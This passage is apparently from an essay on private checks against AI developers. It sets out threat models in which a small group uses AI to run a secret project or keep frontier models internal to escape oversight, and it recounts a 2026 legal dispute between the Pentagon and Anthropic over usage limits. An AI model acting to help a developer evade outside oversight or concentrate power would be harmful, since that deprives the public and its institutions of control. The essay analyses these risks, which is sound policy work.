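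A project is much easier to keep secret when few people work on it. Suppose a reckless project needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and telling outsiders. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Finding 20 loyal people is also easier than finding 1,000.

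A developer could also escape most outside checks by keeping its best models for itself. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra warns that a company with a large enough lead might do this, and might use its models to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Customers such as banks would have no contract to cancel, and independent testers couldn't buy access to the models. The developer might still make plenty of money by using the models to design medicines or write software and selling the results.

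Developers are a long way from this kind of independence. They have promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing and need customers' money to do it. They also need chips from factories that employ many thousands of people, most of them in other countries. So suppliers would probably keep their leverage longest of all the private parties, but they have one of the weakest motives to use it.

Hadshar acknowledges a strong objection to her argument. Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including some of today's elites, so one would expect them to prevent it. She replies that they might fail because events could move too fast for courts and legislatures, a war or mass unemployment could distract people, rising investments could keep many of the rich content, or people might not notice. The last reason seems the most serious for private checks, because outsiders can see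 very little of a model that a developer uses only internally.

Cotra suggests that the law could require developers to sell any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. She adds that a third party would have to verify both. A drawback of the first requirement is that it would have made Anthropic, which offered Mythos only to selected partners, choose between selling it to everyone and not using it. Hadshar's suggestion of giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best models is less risky, since it would let them keep up with developers without putting every dangerous model on general sale.

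### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Developers and the private parties that might restrain them all have to deal with the government. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for a limit it had placed on its own product. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the facts.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing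 law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

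Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, both sell cloud services to the military, so the ban, taken literally, could have crippled the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that Hegseth had no authority for such a ban, and that the government had never before publicly used the label against an American company. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

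Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the talks collapsing. Altman had said earlier that week that OpenAI would also keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating, according to a report in *The Atlantic* that Hvylya summarised. Hegseth's remark about other vendors had proved correct. A developer's limit on its product does little to restrain a customer who can buy a similar product elsewhere.

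Many of the rivals' employees, by contrast, sided with Anthropic. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse the same two uses, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned. OpenAI still kept the contract but changed some of the wording after users and staff objected.

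Customers split according to how much they depended on the government. Many ordinary users moved to Claude, but federal agencies dropped it within days. One State Department message attributed the decision to the president ("Per POTUS"). Anthropic said some private clients also paused or reduced their contracts, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is not a “supply chain risk” according to a federal judge*. Anthropic warned that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

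Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Lin blocked the first designation in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had justified the label in a four-page memo by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

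On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the second statute, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The statute covers suppliers who manipulate a system to "deny" its use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, explains that the majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading a supplier's motives don't matter, and openly enforcing a contract term can count as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for saboteurs who act by deception.

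Lin's ruling remained in force, so one designation was unlawful and the other stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, well beyond what the formal designation requires.

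The Pentagon had a reasonable point that an elected government should decide how its armed forces operate, and that a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. According to an official's court declaration, Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for exceptions. That would be a good reason to buy from someone else, but a poor one for telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. That instruction turned one customer's decision to leave into a threat to all the other customers.

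Anthropic survived because it could afford two lawsuits and had a product the government still wanted. A small evaluator or a specialist insurer has neither advantage. If the appeals court's reading stands, a cloud company that sold the Pentagon computing on condition of an outside safety review would also have to consider that the Pentagon might call that condition a supply chain risk.

### Private checks and public law

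Anthropic's defence against the government relied on the Constitution and on statutes that limit what a defence secretary may do. Other private checks also depend on law. An evaluator's right to publish is valuable because a court would enforce it. An insurer asks about a developer's safeguards because a court might make the developer pay for an accident. An employee who reports a danger to the attorney general needs a statute to protect her job.

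Some people nevertheless hope that private arrangements can replace most regulation. Ball doesn't go that far, but his principles point in that direction, since he wants collective action against AI's gravest risks to be as narrow and modest as possible. Private arrangements do sometimes work well. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in 1992 how New York's diamond dealers settled disputes before their own arbitrators. If a dealer ignored a ruling, his club told diamond exchanges around the world, and few people would trade with him again.

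The diamond dealers' system works because a dealer who cheats mainly hurts other dealers, who can refuse to deal with him. A reckless AI developer may mainly hurt strangers, so its business partners could keep trading with it and might even make more money by doing so.

In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues that democracies can't leave the defence of their values to companies. She thinks the Pentagon dispute shows that public institutions have failed, because a private company had to insist on basic ethical limits. She wants governments to begin with their own purchases, by demanding safety tests and excluding companies that fall short. These purchases amount to about 13% of GDP in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. She says laws should follow, as they did for medicines and bridges. *Amoral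 Drift* similarly concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not rely on private arrangements.

Ramos is right that private checks are not enough, but the same dispute shows a problem with her first remedy, because the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to remove a safety limit rather than impose one. People who distrust regulation can fairly ask whether a hostile government would misuse a licensing agency too.

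Hegseth singled out one company, gave it no hearing before he announced the label, and claimed a power over contractors that no statute gave him. It would be harder to punish a critic under a law that set the same published test for every developer, required written reasons, and let a court review the evidence. Congress could also fix the supply chain statutes. In July 2026 it was considering a defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.
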